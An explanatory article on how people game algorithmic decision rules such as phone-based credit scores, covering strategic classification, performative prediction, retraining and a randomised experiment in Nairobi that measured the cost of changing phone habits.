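# Controlled experiments on how people respond to algorithmic decision rules

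## Decision rules, behavioural responses and controlled experiments

A decision rule is a fixed procedure, often a formula fitted to data, that turns recorded facts about a person or item into a decision, a score or a ranking. Banks use decision rules to grant loans, employers to sort job applications, welfare offices to allot benefits and online platforms to rank posts. People often change what they do once they know, or guess, which facts count in their favour, and a formula that predicted well on old records can then predict badly. Researchers measure this response with controlled experiments, in which they randomly assign people different rules, or different information about a rule, and compare their behaviour.

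The lender Tala offers small loans in Kenya through an app that reads the data on an applicant's smartphone and produces a credit score within 20 seconds. According to How we made it in Africa's *How calling your mother can help you get a micro-loan in Kenya*, an older profile of the company, Tala rated people as more creditworthy if they called their mother often and if they saved their contacts with both a first name and a surname. It had also found that people with car-racing games on their phones repaid more often than people with zombie games. An applicant who reads that profile can rename their contacts, call their mother and change their games in an afternoon without becoming any more able to repay.

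Patterns in mobile phone records can predict whether people repay credit. Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, studied 7,068 subscribers whom a South American telecom had moved from prepaid to monthly billing. They built about 5,500 indicators from call and text records, and the fifth of subscribers whom their method rated riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth it rated safest. But every record dated from before the switch, when these subscribers had no reason to change whom they called to improve a score.

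Borrowers in Kenya now have a reason to adapt their behaviour to lenders' decision rules. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) reports 252 licensed digital lenders, which had made 8.37 million loans worth 150.56 billion shillings by May 2026. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports on nine months of fieldwork among Nairobi's credit scorers. A data scientist at a large bank told the researchers that customers who learn that frequent account use raises their limit can push the limit up. The bank therefore bases only 15% of the final score on its own score and takes the rest from credit reference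 bureaus. This testimony describes what borrowers can do and what lenders fear, but not how many borrowers do it.

### Gaming and improvement

A feature is a recorded fact that a rule uses, such as the number of calls made in a week. The decision subject is the person about whom the rule decides. Some systems also have a decision-maker, a person who sees the rule's output and makes the final decision, like the American judge who looks at a risk score before releasing or jailing a defendant. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that the two positions are unequal because decision-makers can act on a recommendation, while decision subjects can only respond to it, appeal it or contest it.

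A behavioural response is a change in what people do or report that a decision rule causes. Some responses are gaming, which means changing a feature to get a better decision without changing the quality the rule-setter wants to detect. For example, a borrower might send more texts because texts raise their score. Other responses improve that quality, as when a borrower starts paying existing debts on time to raise their score and becomes a lower credit risk.

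Researchers usually define the difference between gaming a decision rule and improving in causal terms. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a feature is causal if changing it changes the person's true quality, and a proxy if it is only correlated with that quality. Studying harder to get into a school changes a causal feature. Other cases are harder to classify. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) gives the example of an employer who rewards punctuality, which may or may not make workers more productive. The paper proves that anyone who succeeds in encouraging improvement must have solved a non-trivial causal inference problem.

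*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) presents a newer model that does without the sorting. It assumes that the link between features and quality survives people's changes, so someone who moves to a new set of features becomes as likely to qualify as the people who always had them. That is a strong assumption for phone habits, because a person who starts calling home daily to please a lender would have to become as likely to repay as the people who always called.

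Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that gaming can sometimes improve a prediction's accuracy. This can happen when the people the rule-setter wants to accept find a feature easier to change than others do, because changing it then helps distinguish them.

### Old warnings and newer theories

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once an authority relies on it for control. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) repeats the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas argued that past relationships in economic data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because households and firms had made their plans around the old one. In the same decade,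 the psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more officials base decisions on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it tracks. His examples included school test scores. These arguments do not tell a lender how many borrowers will change their behaviour in response to a lending rule.

Computer scientists later modelled the problem as a game between a rule-setter and an applicant. In *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), the rule-setter publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. The applicant sees the rule and may change their features before it is applied, at a cost that both players know. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and rejection −1, so the applicant will change their features if this turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. In the paper's example, a school admits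 children by the number of books at home because that number correlates with success in school, but parents can buy books and leave them unread.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the school wants families that owned at least 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.05 on the same scale. If the school sets the bar at 100, a family with 61 books buys 39 more for 1.95 and gets in. If it sets the bar at 139, a family with 100 books will still buy the missing 39, but a family with 99 would need 40, which cost exactly 2, and does not buy them. The school again admits only the families it wanted, though those with between 100 and 138 books have had to buy more to get in. The school can calculate this bar because it knows what a book costs, but nobody knows in advance how much money and effort it takes a borrower to change a phone habit.

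Performativity is the effect of a prediction or decision rule on the data or outcomes it is about, and gaming is one way it can arise. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a bank that rates an applicant as risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely even though nobody has gamed anything. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road clogs.

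In the notation of Perdomo and colleagues, $\theta$ stands for the settings of a rule, such as the weight it puts on calls and on texts, and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of features and outcomes that appears once the lender uses the rule with those settings. The quantity to make small is the performative risk:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

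Here $z$ is one person's record, $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction about that person, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everyone in $D(\theta)$. Because $\theta$ appears twice in this formula, changing the settings alters people's records as well as the predictions. In textbook machine learning the data come from a fixed $D$, so only the predictions change.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a review that shares its main title with the earlier paper, trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast must turn out wrong because people act on it. In 1954, three economists replied that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication. To find it, the forecaster must know how people respond. A lender has the same problem with $D(\theta)$,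 because it has records of what happened under the rule it used but wants to know what would happen under another.

### How a controlled experiment works

Observing what happens after a rule is introduced gives only weak evidence of how people respond to it. Mwesigwa and colleagues describe a Nairobi start-up, under the pseudonym Moonshot, whose first scoring model led to a repayment rate of about 20%. One staff member thought that people with large cash flows did not mind small penalties and paid their other lenders first. The formula may therefore have been wrong from the start, although a lender could easily attribute the low rate to borrowers gaming it. Comparing one month with the next is also weak evidence, because harvests, school fees and competitors' offers change too.

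A controlled experiment avoids this problem by comparing people who face different conditions at the same time. Suppose a lender wants to know whether counting texts in its rule makes borrowers send more. Each borrower has two potential outcomes: the number of texts they would send next week if the rule ignored texts, $Y(0)$, and the number they would send if they knew the rule counted them, $Y(1)$. The difference between them is the effect of the rule on that borrower. Nobody can observe it, because the borrower lives through the week only once. The table gives both potential outcomes for eight invented borrowers.

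| Borrower | Texts if the rule ignores them, Y(0) | Texts if the rule counts them, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| B | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| D | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| E | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| F | 12 | 26 | 14 |
| G | 22 | 24 | 2 |
| H | 28 | 32 | 4 |
| Mean | 23 | 28 | 5 |

The average treatment effect is 28 − 23 = 5 texts a week. This is the experiment's estimand, the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. A real researcher sees only one of the two numbers for each borrower and has to estimate the effect from half the table.

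Suppose first that B, C, E and H, who already text a lot, hear from friends that texts count, and the other borrowers hear nothing. The four who know about the rule send an average of 34.5 texts and the other four send 15.5, a gap of 19. But the first four would have sent 15 more on average even without the rule, so the rule added only 4 to their average. Collecting data on thousands more borrowers of the same kinds would leave the gap at 19.

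Suppose the researcher now draws four names at random for the treatment group, who learn that the rule counts texts. The other four form the control group, under a rule that ignores texts. If the researcher draws A, C, E and G, the treatment group averages 30.5 texts and the control group 20.5, so the estimate is 10. If the researcher draws A, D, F and H, the averages are 23.5 and 29, and the estimate is −5.5. Both estimates are far from the true effect of 5. But there are 70 ways to draw four names from eight, and the average of all 70 estimates is exactly 5, because each borrower is in each group in half of the draws. Random assignment makes the difference in means right on average, even if the researcher doesn't know which borrowers text a lot or why.

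The standard error measures how far a single draw is likely to stray from the true average effect. It is the standard deviation of the estimate over all the draws that could have happened. For these eight borrowers it is about 6.5 texts, which is larger than the effect itself, so an experiment of this size is close to useless. With 800 borrowers of the same mixture, half in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.6 texts. In practice the researcher estimates it from the spread within the two groups, and a range of about two standard errors either side of the estimate will contain the true average effect in roughly 95 of 100 such experiments.

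Even a large experiment estimates only the average effect, not the individual effects in the last column of the table. An average of 5 could come from everyone sending five more texts or from a few people sending many more. The table is also correct only if treating one borrower doesn't change how much the others text, which fails if B replies to all the extra messages from A. Statisticians call this interference, and it affects the choice of whom to randomise.

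### Three questions for an experiment

The simplest question is whether a rule changes behaviour at all. The researcher can study this with the eight borrowers by comparing the means of two groups. In the notation above, this compares $D(\theta)$ at two settings of $\theta$, one with a weight on texts and one without.

A lender choosing a rule needs to know how much behaviour would change under each option. Practitioners in Nairobi told Mwesigwa and colleagues that they usually keep a model below 20 features. Even if each of 20 features could take only a zero, low or high weight, there would be about 3.5 billion possible rules, too many for any lender to try. Researchers therefore have to test a few rules and use assumptions about how hard each habit is to change to predict responses to the rest. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight do this in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), the later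 version of their paper, using a randomised experiment on phone users in Kenya.

Accurate prediction does not establish whether the result is good for the people affected. Liu and colleagues contrast two efforts to help students finish their studies. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme built on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, whereas an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested weak effects or none. The trial is stronger evidence, but it tested the advising and the data together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

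A borrower who learns the rule and gets a bigger loan may be better off, or may be in trouble a month later. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite annualised interest above 100% and default rates as high as 40% on Kenyan digital loans. By 2020 the credit bureaus had blacklisted more than 2.6 million people, about 15% of them over debts of less than two US dollars. An experiment that counts only texts cannot show whether borrowers end up better off. The researcher would need to follow the same borrowers' repayments, debts and credit records for months afterwards.

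## Why past data and repeated retraining do not reveal the response

Past records usually can't show how people will respond to a new rule, because data collected under one rule show how people behave under that rule. Otherwise, most lenders, employers and welfare offices could use the years of records they already hold instead of running an experiment, which takes months and costs money.

The model of phone habits in Björkegren and colleagues makes the gap easy to see. With a single habit, a person's behaviour under a rule is

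$$x^*(\beta) = \bar{x} + \frac{\beta}{c}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the person's natural level, such as the number of texts they would send if texts didn't affect their score, $\beta$ is the reward the rule attaches to each text, and $c$ reflects how hard it is for them to change the habit. Before the rule exists, $\beta$ is zero and the last term vanishes whatever the value of $c$, so records from that period contain no information about $c$, however many there are. Once the lender starts rewarding texts, its records show only the sum of the natural level and the response to the rule. A borrower who sends 30 texts may always have sent 30, or may have sent 20 and added 10 for the score. To separate the natural level from the response, the lender has to observe similar people under at least two values of $\beta$.

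When a decision rule changes, past data cover two versions of it, but the new rule may be part of a wider reform. In 2017, New Jersey nearly abolished cash bail and also began requiring judges to consider an algorithmic risk score. Liu and colleagues point out that the effects of such scores are hard to separate from those of the reforms that came with them.

### Comparing people with different predictions

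Old records can also be used to compare people who received different predictions from the same rule. For example, a hypothetical employment office scores newly unemployed people from 0 to 100 on their risk of being out of work a year later. It flags everyone at 60 or above as high risk, and caseworkers see the flag. The flag might help people if caseworkers offer them a training course, or harm them if caseworkers stop sending them to good vacancies.

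Of 1,000 people, the rule flags 300. A year later, 150 of the 300 (50%) are still out of work, compared with 140 of the other 700 (20%). Both columns of the table fit these records exactly.

| | If the flag helps | If the flag harms |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people still out of work (observed) | 50% | 50% |
| The same people without the flag (unobserved) | 60% | 40% |
| Unflagged people still out of work (observed) | 20% | 20% |
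| Gap between flagged and unflagged people | 30 points | 30 points |
| True effect of the flag on flagged people | −10 points | +10 points |

In the left column, the flag prevented a year of unemployment for 30 people, and in the right column it left 30 people without a job they would otherwise have had. As with the eight borrowers, the gap combines the flag's effect with a difference that already existed.

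The usual fix, comparing flagged and unflagged people of the same age, schooling and work history, is impossible here because the rule computes the score from exactly those features, so two people who share them all have the same flag. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that without further assumptions nobody can recover the effect of a prediction from records made under such a rule, however many records there are. If caseworkers sometimes override the flag, some similar people will get different treatment, but a caseworker who overrides it probably noticed something about the person that the records leave out.

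The paper also calculates how much error this causes when the rule changes. Suppose the outcome is the sum of a part that depends on a person's features and $\alpha$ times the prediction. A model fitted only to features and outcomes absorbs the effect of the old predictions unnoticed. Under a new rule, its mean squared error rises by $\alpha^2$ times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the new rule moves everyone's predicted risk by 20 percentage points, the old model will be off by 10 points. The extra error is zero only if predictions have no effect on outcomes or the new rule makes the same predictions as the old one.

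### Retraining on fresh data

Many companies deal with changing behaviour by retraining, which means refitting the rule to data collected while an earlier version was in use. If people start sending more texts, the new data will include the extra texts, and the rule should adjust.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 people. Each person has three features and a right score, which is the score a fully informed rule-setter would give them. The right score is 3 times feature 1, plus a tenth of each of the other two features, plus a constant and some noise. Feature 1 is also the easiest to fake, while feature 2 is twice as hard to change and feature 3 four times as hard. A random half can fake all three features ten times more easily than the other half, regardless of their right score. Everyone knows the rule, wants a high score, and fakes their features until faking more isn't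 worth the effort.

The table shows what happens when the rule-setter fits the rule by ordinary least squares, which picks the weights that minimize squared loss, and then repeatedly refits it to the latest round of data.

| Rule | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Weight on feature 3 | Loss on training data | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 1st fit | 3.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198.12 |
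| 2nd fit | −0.02 | 2.84 | −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491.03 |
| 3rd fit | 3.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,214.57 |
| 4th fit | −0.02 | 2.84 | −2.34 | 1.89 | 1,487.82 |
| 1,001st fit | 3.54 | −0.52 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 8,401.06 |
| 1,002nd fit | 0.30 | 2.60 | −2.16 | 1.57 | 1,101.25 |
| Rule that anticipates gaming | 0.29 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The loss jumps from 0.25 to about 4,198 because of gaming. When feature 1 has a weight of 3.01, people who fake easily raise it by about 30 and gain about 91 points, while the others raise it by 3 and gain 9. These gains far exceed the spread of the right scores, which have a standard deviation of only about 3. With these settings, giving everybody the average score would result in a loss of only about 10.

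In the data for the second fit, feature 1 mostly reflects who is good at faking. Least squares therefore drops it and relies on features 2 and 3, which people previously had little reason to fake. People then fake those and leave feature 1 alone. Feature 1 returns to its natural values and again looks like an excellent predictor, and the third fit restores the first rule almost exactly. Each version has a loss below 2 on its own training data, so a lender that checked each new version against last month's records would approve them all.

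The rule that anticipates gaming puts more weight on features that are harder to fake. Its constant term is also lower than that of the first least-squares rule (−0.94 against 0.20), which cancels the average gain from gaming. Nobody games in the old records, so this correction makes the rule do slightly worse in training than in use. Its loss of 6.86 is only modestly better than the 10 from treating everybody alike, because gaming has destroyed much of the information in feature 1.

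The authors chose these settings to illustrate severe damage from gaming, and their rule-setter knows how faking costs vary across people, which a real lender would have to find out. In their field experiment in Kenya, disclosing an ordinary rule raised its prediction error by 23%, a much smaller loss of accuracy than in the simulation.

### When retraining settles down

Other settings produce a rule that stops moving. An invented case with one feature shows where the difference lies. Suppose the feature has a standard deviation of 1 and equals the right score until people start gaming it. Under a weight of $b$, people push the feature up, some further than others, and these differences have a standard deviation of $s \times b$ and no connection with the right score. Least squares on the new data then gives the weight

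$$b_{\text{next}} = \frac{1}{1+s^2b^2}$$

If $s$ is 1, the weights run 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and approach 0.68. If $s$ is 3, they run 1, 0.1, 0.92, 0.12 and end up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. The weights settle when $s$ is below 2 and keep alternating when it is above 2. A high weight makes people game a lot, so the next weight is low. People then game less, and the weight rises again. If people differ enough in how far they go, each correction overshoots by too much for the weights to settle.

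A rule that retraining no longer changes is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best rule for the data it produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that retraining will reach such a rule if the loss function has a sufficiently pronounced single minimum and the data that appear under each rule, $D(\theta)$, change smoothly enough as the rule changes. This theory also assumes that people react to each version of the rule as though it were the first they had seen.

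A stable rule is not necessarily the best one available. In the invented case with $s = 1$, the settled weight of 0.68 has a loss of 0.32, once the constant has absorbed the average gain, while a weight of 0.59 would have a loss of only 0.29. Retraining would not settle at 0.59 even if the lender started there, because least squares fitted to data collected at that weight gives 0.74. The lender can easily check that a rule is stable using only data collected under it, but to know that it is the best, the lender would have to know how every other rule would perform on the data *that* rule would produce.

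Retraining does much better when it uses all the data so far instead of only the latest round. In the online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues reran their simulation this way. The loss fell to 10.11 at the third fit and 8.55 at the fourth, and eventually settled at 7.19, close to the 6.86 of the rule that anticipates gaming. But the rule-setter still incurred losses of 4,198 and 1,491 in the first two rounds.

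They also used the phone habits and faking costs they had measured in Kenya to simulate retraining on the latest round of data. The refitted rules came close to the gaming-aware rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for predicting income, but for predicting scores on a reasoning test, the rule ended up less accurate than before any retraining.

An earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), objects that retraining reveals gaming only through mistaken decisions. That may be tolerable for a platform that ranks videos, but it can be expensive for a lender. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out a digital lender's formula, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished before the lender would have refit its model.

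### When past data are enough

Old records can still reveal the effect of a rule if something other than people's own characteristics and choices determined how the rule treated them. Economists call this a natural experiment.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which records are enough to learn the effect of a prediction, provided the organisation kept the predictions along with the features and outcomes. In the simplest, the rule already involves some chance, for instance because the operator adds random noise to each prediction to protect privacy. Similar people then get different predictions by chance, and the analyst can compare their outcomes. If the noise is small, this comparison works only for new rules whose predictions are close to the old ones. In lending, the noise would make interest rates partly random, which regulation does not currently allow, according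 to the paper.

The second situation requires no randomness, but the rule must be more complicated than the direct relationship between the feature and the outcome. Suppose that, apart from any effect of the prediction, unemployment rises linearly with some feature $x$, that the rule predicts $x^2$, and that the outcomes follow $2x + 0.5x^2$. The $x^2$ term can only have come from the prediction, so each unit of prediction adds 0.5 to the outcome. If the rule had predicted $x$ instead, the outcomes would have followed $2.5x$, and no one could tell how much of the 2.5 was due to the prediction. The method depends on the assumption that the direct relationship is linear, which the records can't confirm.

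Finally, a rule that sorts people into classes, such as flagged and unflagged, treats people who are nearly alike very differently if they fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. If the flag adds the same amount to everyone's outcome and everything else varies smoothly, the records are enough to work out its effect on the whole population.

The paper tests all three conditions using features from US Census data and simulated outcomes. When one of the conditions held, a model that took the recorded prediction as an extra input forecast well under a new rule, but when none did, the extra input made forecasts worse. Because the effect of the predictions was itself simulated, the test supports the mathematics but doesn't show how often real records meet the conditions. The theory also assumes that people's features don't change in response to the predictions, which rules out gaming. The paper recommends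 using such models for small updates to a rule and not for large ones.

Regression discontinuity is the established method for rules with a cutoff. In the employment office, people who score 59 and 60 have almost the same risk, but only those who score 60 get the flag. Suppose 44% of people just below the line are still out of work after a year, compared with 36% of those just above it. Risk should rise slightly with the score, so the drop of 8 percentage points is the effect of the flag. The analyst fits one line to the outcomes on each side and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff, as *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (2025) describes.

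Often the cutoff only makes a treatment more likely. Suppose 20% of people just below the line and 70% of people just above it take a training course. If the flag affects the outcome only through the course, the analyst divides the 8 points by the difference of 0.5 and gets 16 points. This is the effect of the course on compliers, the people who take it if they score just above the line but not if they score just below it. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026), a collection of test problems in causal analysis, treats this design as an example of using an instrument, something that shifts who gets a treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. A rota that assigns jobseekers to caseworkers can also be an instrument, if some caseworkers send far more people on courses than others.

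These estimates apply near the cutoff, so they give an office good evidence about moving it from 60 to 58 but very little about flagging everyone. Feng and Hu (2024), in *Identifying average causal effect in regression discontinuity design with auxiliary data*, observe that most research on the method estimates effects only at the cutoff, and their own approach to estimating effects away from it needs an additional source of data.

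Gaming can also break the method. If people can nudge their score from 59 to 60, those just above the line will include the best informed and most determined, so they are no longer comparable to those just below it. But this failure is also evidence that people game the rule. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover studied the poverty score that Colombia used to allocate welfare benefits. After local officials received the formula, an unnaturally large number of households appeared just on the eligible side of the cutoff. Camacho and Conover could detect this response in old records without an experiment, but only the response to the formula Colombia was already using.

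### Observational estimates beside randomised ones

Researchers can check non-experimental methods by applying them to a question that a randomised experiment has already answered. Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 for the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American programme of the 1970s that offered temporary jobs to a random selection of disadvantaged applicants. Men who got a place earned $886 more in 1978 than men who lost the draw. LaLonde then replaced the men who lost the draw with men from a national household survey, as an analyst without an experiment would have had to do. Participants earned $15,578 less than this new comparison group. Adjusting for age, schooling and race cut the shortfall to about $8,100, and adjusting for everything available, including earlier earnings, still left a shortfall of about $1,200.

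In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalysed a subset of these men, for whom the experimental estimate was $1,794. They compared participants with survey respondents who had looked equally likely to join the programme, and with the two largest survey groups they came within a few hundred dollars of that estimate. In 2005 Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd found that this success depended heavily on which men and which background facts the analysis included, so without the experiment nobody would have known which estimate to believe.

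Online advertising is closer to the problem of decision rules, because a platform's own rule chooses who sees an advertisement and tends to choose people who are predicted to respond. Brett Gordon and colleagues (2019) compared several observational methods with 15 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook. In half of the experiments, the estimated percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three whichever method they used. Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer (2023) still found large errors with better data, which covered 663 experiments and more than 5,000 features per user. For outcomes close to a purchase, the median increase in the experiments was 5%, but a machine-learning adjustment gave 24% and matching similar users gave 64%.

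Regression discontinuity has a much better record. Duncan Chaplin, Thomas Cook and colleagues (2018) compared discontinuity and randomised estimates at the same cutoff in 15 studies and found an average bias below 0.01 standard deviations.

All these comparisons concern the effect of a treatment such as a job or an advertisement. Björkegren and colleagues compared their experimental measurements of the cost of gaming with a cheaper substitute. They asked 171 people, including researchers and staff of the Nairobi centre that ran the study, to predict how Kenyans would change various phone habits for money. The correlation between the costs implied by these predictions and the measured costs was 0.30. Respondents had some idea of which habits were costlier to fake, but little idea of how much costlier. Their answers implied that an outgoing call was about 1.4 times as costly to fake as a text,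 whereas in the experiment it was about 14 times as costly.

Even such rough guesses can help. In simulations of disclosed rules for predicting income, the typical error was $3.88 for an ordinary rule, $3.64 for one that used the survey's costs and $3.59 for one that used the measured costs. For predicting scores on the reasoning test, the survey's costs brought no improvement and the measured costs brought very little.

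## Randomising the weights of a decision rule

A lender's old records don't show how hard it is for people to change their phone habits, so Björkegren and colleagues measured this by paying people in Nairobi random amounts to change theirs. They used the results to build decision rules that account for gaming, tested these alongside ordinary rules, and told some participants exactly how the rules worked. They know of no earlier study that tested such rules on people with a real incentive to game them.

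Financial regulations stopped the researchers from lending money to participants, so they instead paid people based on a rule's predictions from their phone use, for example paying more to those the rule classified as high earners. The weekly payouts were similar to a typical Kenyan digital loan at the time (about $4.80).

### The app and the weekly challenges

In 2019 and early 2020, 1,557 people installed Smart Sensing, an app that the researchers built with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. The study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists a target of about 1,200, but a larger budget later paid for more participants. Participants were adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to the centre. They answered a survey about their income, education and family and took a short reasoning test, which gave the researchers the true values that a rule would later try to predict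 for each person.

The app ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features, including the timing of calls and texts, app use, battery level, wifi connections and location. Every Wednesday at noon, it invited participants to opt in to that week's challenge. They had until 1 p.m. the next Tuesday to complete it and another 21 hours to upload their data. The centre paid them by mobile money on Wednesday.

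The app showed people their challenge only after they had opted in. If they had seen it first, people with a poor offer might have stayed out, and the groups would no longer have been comparable.

In a control week, all participants got the same payment however they used their phones. Everyone's first week was a control week, and in each later week about a third of the sample had one.

In a simple week, the payment depended on one habit. One challenge paid 12 Kenyan shillings, about 12 US cents, for every incoming call up to a maximum of 250 shillings. The researchers drew the habit and the rate at random. The possible rates were −2r, −r, r, 2r, 4r and 8r, with r set for each habit so that someone at the 90th percentile of normal use would reach the maximum payment at the highest rate. If that person makes 50 calls a week and the maximum is 1,000 shillings, 8r is 20 shillings and the six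 rates are −5, −2.5, 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 shillings per call. With a negative rate, participants started with a larger sum and lost some of it for each call.

The maximum weakens the incentive for the heaviest users, because a person who has already reached it earns nothing by calling more. This probably makes some habits look a little harder to change than they are.

The last part of the study used complex rules, which combined several features to predict something about the person, as a credit score does.

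### From random payments to costs

The model behind the experiment assumes that people weigh the reward for changing a habit against the trouble it causes them. Suppose a person naturally sends $\bar{x}$ texts a week and a rule pays $\beta$ for each text. If they send $x$ texts, their payoff is

$$u(x) = \beta x - \frac{c}{2}(x-\bar{x})^2$$

The last term is the cost of departing from their natural level, and it grows with the square of the change. Each further text is therefore more trouble than the one before. The first extra text costs roughly $c$ and the tenth roughly 10 times $c$. The person stops when the next text would cost as much as it pays, which is where the derivative of the payoff is zero:

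$$\beta - c(x-\bar{x}) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^* = \bar{x} + \frac{\beta}{c}$$

The formula that showed why old records contain no information about $c$ also predicts how people will respond to a rule. The standard rule for guessing income took 0.395 cents off the payment for every text a person sent, and the researchers estimated $c$ for texts at 0.035. The model predicts that someone who knows this rule will send 0.395 / 0.035, or about 11, fewer texts a week. The rule added 0.625 cents for each call, and $c$ for calls was 0.48, so the same person should make about 1.3 more calls a week.

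Randomising the payment rate lets a researcher measure $c$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people paid nothing for calls make 20 a week on average, those paid 1 cent per call make 22, those paid 2 cents make 24 and those paid 4 cents make 28. The groups have the same natural average because the researcher formed them by lot, so the differences come from the payments. Each cent adds 2 calls, so $1/c$ is 2 and $c$ is 0.5.

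Two rates would be enough to calculate a slope, but six can also show whether the response follows a straight line, as the formula requires. Across all the habits combined, it roughly did, except that people seemed to respond less to deductions than to rewards. This is uncertain because there were few observations with negative rates. But the income rule uses a deduction to discourage texts, so the predicted drop of 11 may be too large.

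The researchers also observed each person over several weeks. They estimated each person's natural level of behaviour from their control weeks and removed changes that affected everyone in the same week. Some of the resulting costs appear below, with the change in behaviour that the formula gives for each extra cent of reward.

| Habit | Estimated cost, c | Weekly change per extra cent |
|---|---|---|
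| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.17 |

The order is plausible, since texts cost less than calls and getting other people to call is harder than calling them. But the individual estimates are rough. In a simple regression on 7,966 person-weeks, an extra cent per text raised the number of texts by 24.5, with a standard error of 16.1. Björkegren and colleagues report such estimates for five habits, and none is more than two standard errors from zero. Taken together, the habits clearly respond to payment (p < 0.001), but the evidence on how much any particular habit changes is weak.

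When the data were noisy, the estimation method also tended to treat a habit as hard to fake. The estimated cost of spending one more percentage point of the week within 500 metres of the Busara office is about 184 billion. This figure probably means the researchers detected no response, since anyone in Nairobi could go and sit near the office.

People also differed in how easily they changed their habits. Those who rated their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier on average. Most of the variation was unrelated to this rating. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as people at the 10th.

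### How the robust rule uses the costs

For comparison, the researchers built standard rules with LASSO, a version of least squares that shrinks the weights and drops the least useful features. They limited each rule to three features so that participants could read it on a small phone screen. LASSO uses people's behaviour in control weeks and assumes that this behaviour will stay the same.

The researchers call their alternative strategy-robust. It picks the constant $\alpha$ and the weights $\beta$ that minimise

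$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(y_i - \alpha - \beta\left(\bar{x}_i + \frac{\beta}{c_i}\right)\right)^2\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the payment the rule-setter would like person $i$ to get. For every candidate set of weights, the computer first works out how each person would behave under those weights and only then measures the error. The rule-setter doesn't know how good each individual is at gaming, so the calculation averages over random draws from the range of abilities in the experiment.

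A person who games a feature raises their score by $\beta^2/c$, the weight times the change in behaviour. Gaming makes the prediction less accurate because $c$ differs between people. If everybody had the same $c$, all scores would rise by the same amount, and a lower constant would cancel the rise. Under the standard income rule, a person with the average $c$ for texts gains 4.5 cents by texting less, while a person who finds this ten times easier gains 45 cents, even if they earn the same income.

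Halving a weight cuts these gains to a quarter but leaves the feature with half of its influence on the score. The robust rule can therefore keep an easily faked feature and give it a small weight. The table shows the researchers' two income rules, in cents.

| Feature | Cost, c | Standard weight | Robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | none |
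| Texts sent or received, 6–10 p.m. | 0.057 | none | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Constant | | 301.1 | 304.6 |

The robust rule cuts the weight on texts by almost three quarters, so the average person gains 0.3 cents from gaming them instead of 4.5 cents. It barely changes the weight on calls, which are harder to fake.

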